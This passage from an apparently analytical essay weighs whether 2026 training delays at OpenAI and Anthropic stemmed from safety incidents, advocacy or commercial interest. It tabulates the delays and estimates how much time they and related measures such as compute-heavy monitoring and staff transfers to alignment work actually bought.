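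The timing supports those who credit the incidents rather than advocacy. Campaigners did not get any major developer to announce a training pause between March 2023 and July 2026, but OpenAI paused within weeks of the incidents. So advocacy alone was not enough. It is much harder to say whether it was necessary, since nobody has seen how these companies would respond to such incidents after three years without campaigners.

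Advocates may have contributed some of the ready-made proposals. Lifland and colleagues wrote about waiting periods, which they called "deployment lags", before Amodei proposed one. OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking ability comes from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. That autumn METR, then called ARC Evals, had been urging developers to commit in advance to stronger precautions at specified levels of capability. A company that discovers a danger can act faster if it already has a rule for it. But no published document shows that Amodei got the idea from Lifland and colleagues, and OpenAI might have written its framework without outside pressure.

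The vocabulary changed as well. By August 2026 the economics blog Noahpinion was describing "pacing" as the established name for intentionally slowing AI, and Amodei took the title of his essay from the staff letter. Miles Brundage's 2022 definition of slowing down covers a similar idea. The word "pacing" let people who rejected a pause ask for a slowdown, and it isn't associated with either doomers or accelerationists. That was probably useful to Amodei, who complained that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of "doomerism". The disadvantage is that "pacing" can describe almost any delay, including one of 14 days.

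If advocacy had an effect, it was most plausibly through staff opinion. Amodei says in his November essay that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees who worry about catastrophe can influence even companies whose leaders don't. But their worry may come more from watching AI take over a growing share of their own work than from years of warnings.

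Several kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations:

- Internal emails and drafts from before the delays could show who proposed them and what they cited. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has already produced an email of this kind from 2015.
- If staff opinion mattered, companies that faced similar incidents should have slowed down more where more employees had signed the July letter. No delay comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have become public at Google, Meta or xAI, but five companies are too few for a firm conclusion.
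- Computing records could show whether a delayed run left chips idle, moved them to safety work, or freed them for other capabilities research.
- A company acting out of commercial interest should end its delay when a rival releases a better model. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's beyond January if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, and doing so in the face of such a release would be difficult to explain as marketing.

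On present evidence, the incidents and the acceleration probably explain why these companies slowed down in 2026 rather than earlier. Advocacy more likely affected what they did once they decided to act. Commercial interest may explain why the measures each company adopted on its own were so mild.

### How much time anyone gained

| Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks in August |
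| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 19 August, after the other work had partly resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From late September until October, so about one to six weeks |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September, with no end date |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

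These periods can't be added up, because they affected different training runs at different companies and other research continued. As of December 2026, the public record shows delays of a few weeks to particular runs at two developers. The only published estimate of how long such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities is Lifland's, which is two to three days for Anthropic's pretraining delay. Nobody can yet show that advocacy caused any of these delays. State laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to disclose safety information but do not slow development.

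Even a complete six-week stop would have been small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as a year ago, the remaining 46 weeks would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. That is still about 1.8 times as much as a full year at the old speed.

Measures that nobody calls a pause could matter more than pauses. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the company had a fixed supply of chips and monitored everything, it could do about a sixth less training, equivalent to losing two months of training a year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

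Anthropic's staff transfers may also help alignment research more than its delay does. If 600 people work on alignment worldwide, a delay of two and a half days gives them time for about four person-years of work. If only 30 of the 100 or more people Anthropic is moving work on alignment, they will do 30 person-years of work in a year, though they may need time to become good at it. They will also no longer be making Claude more capable.
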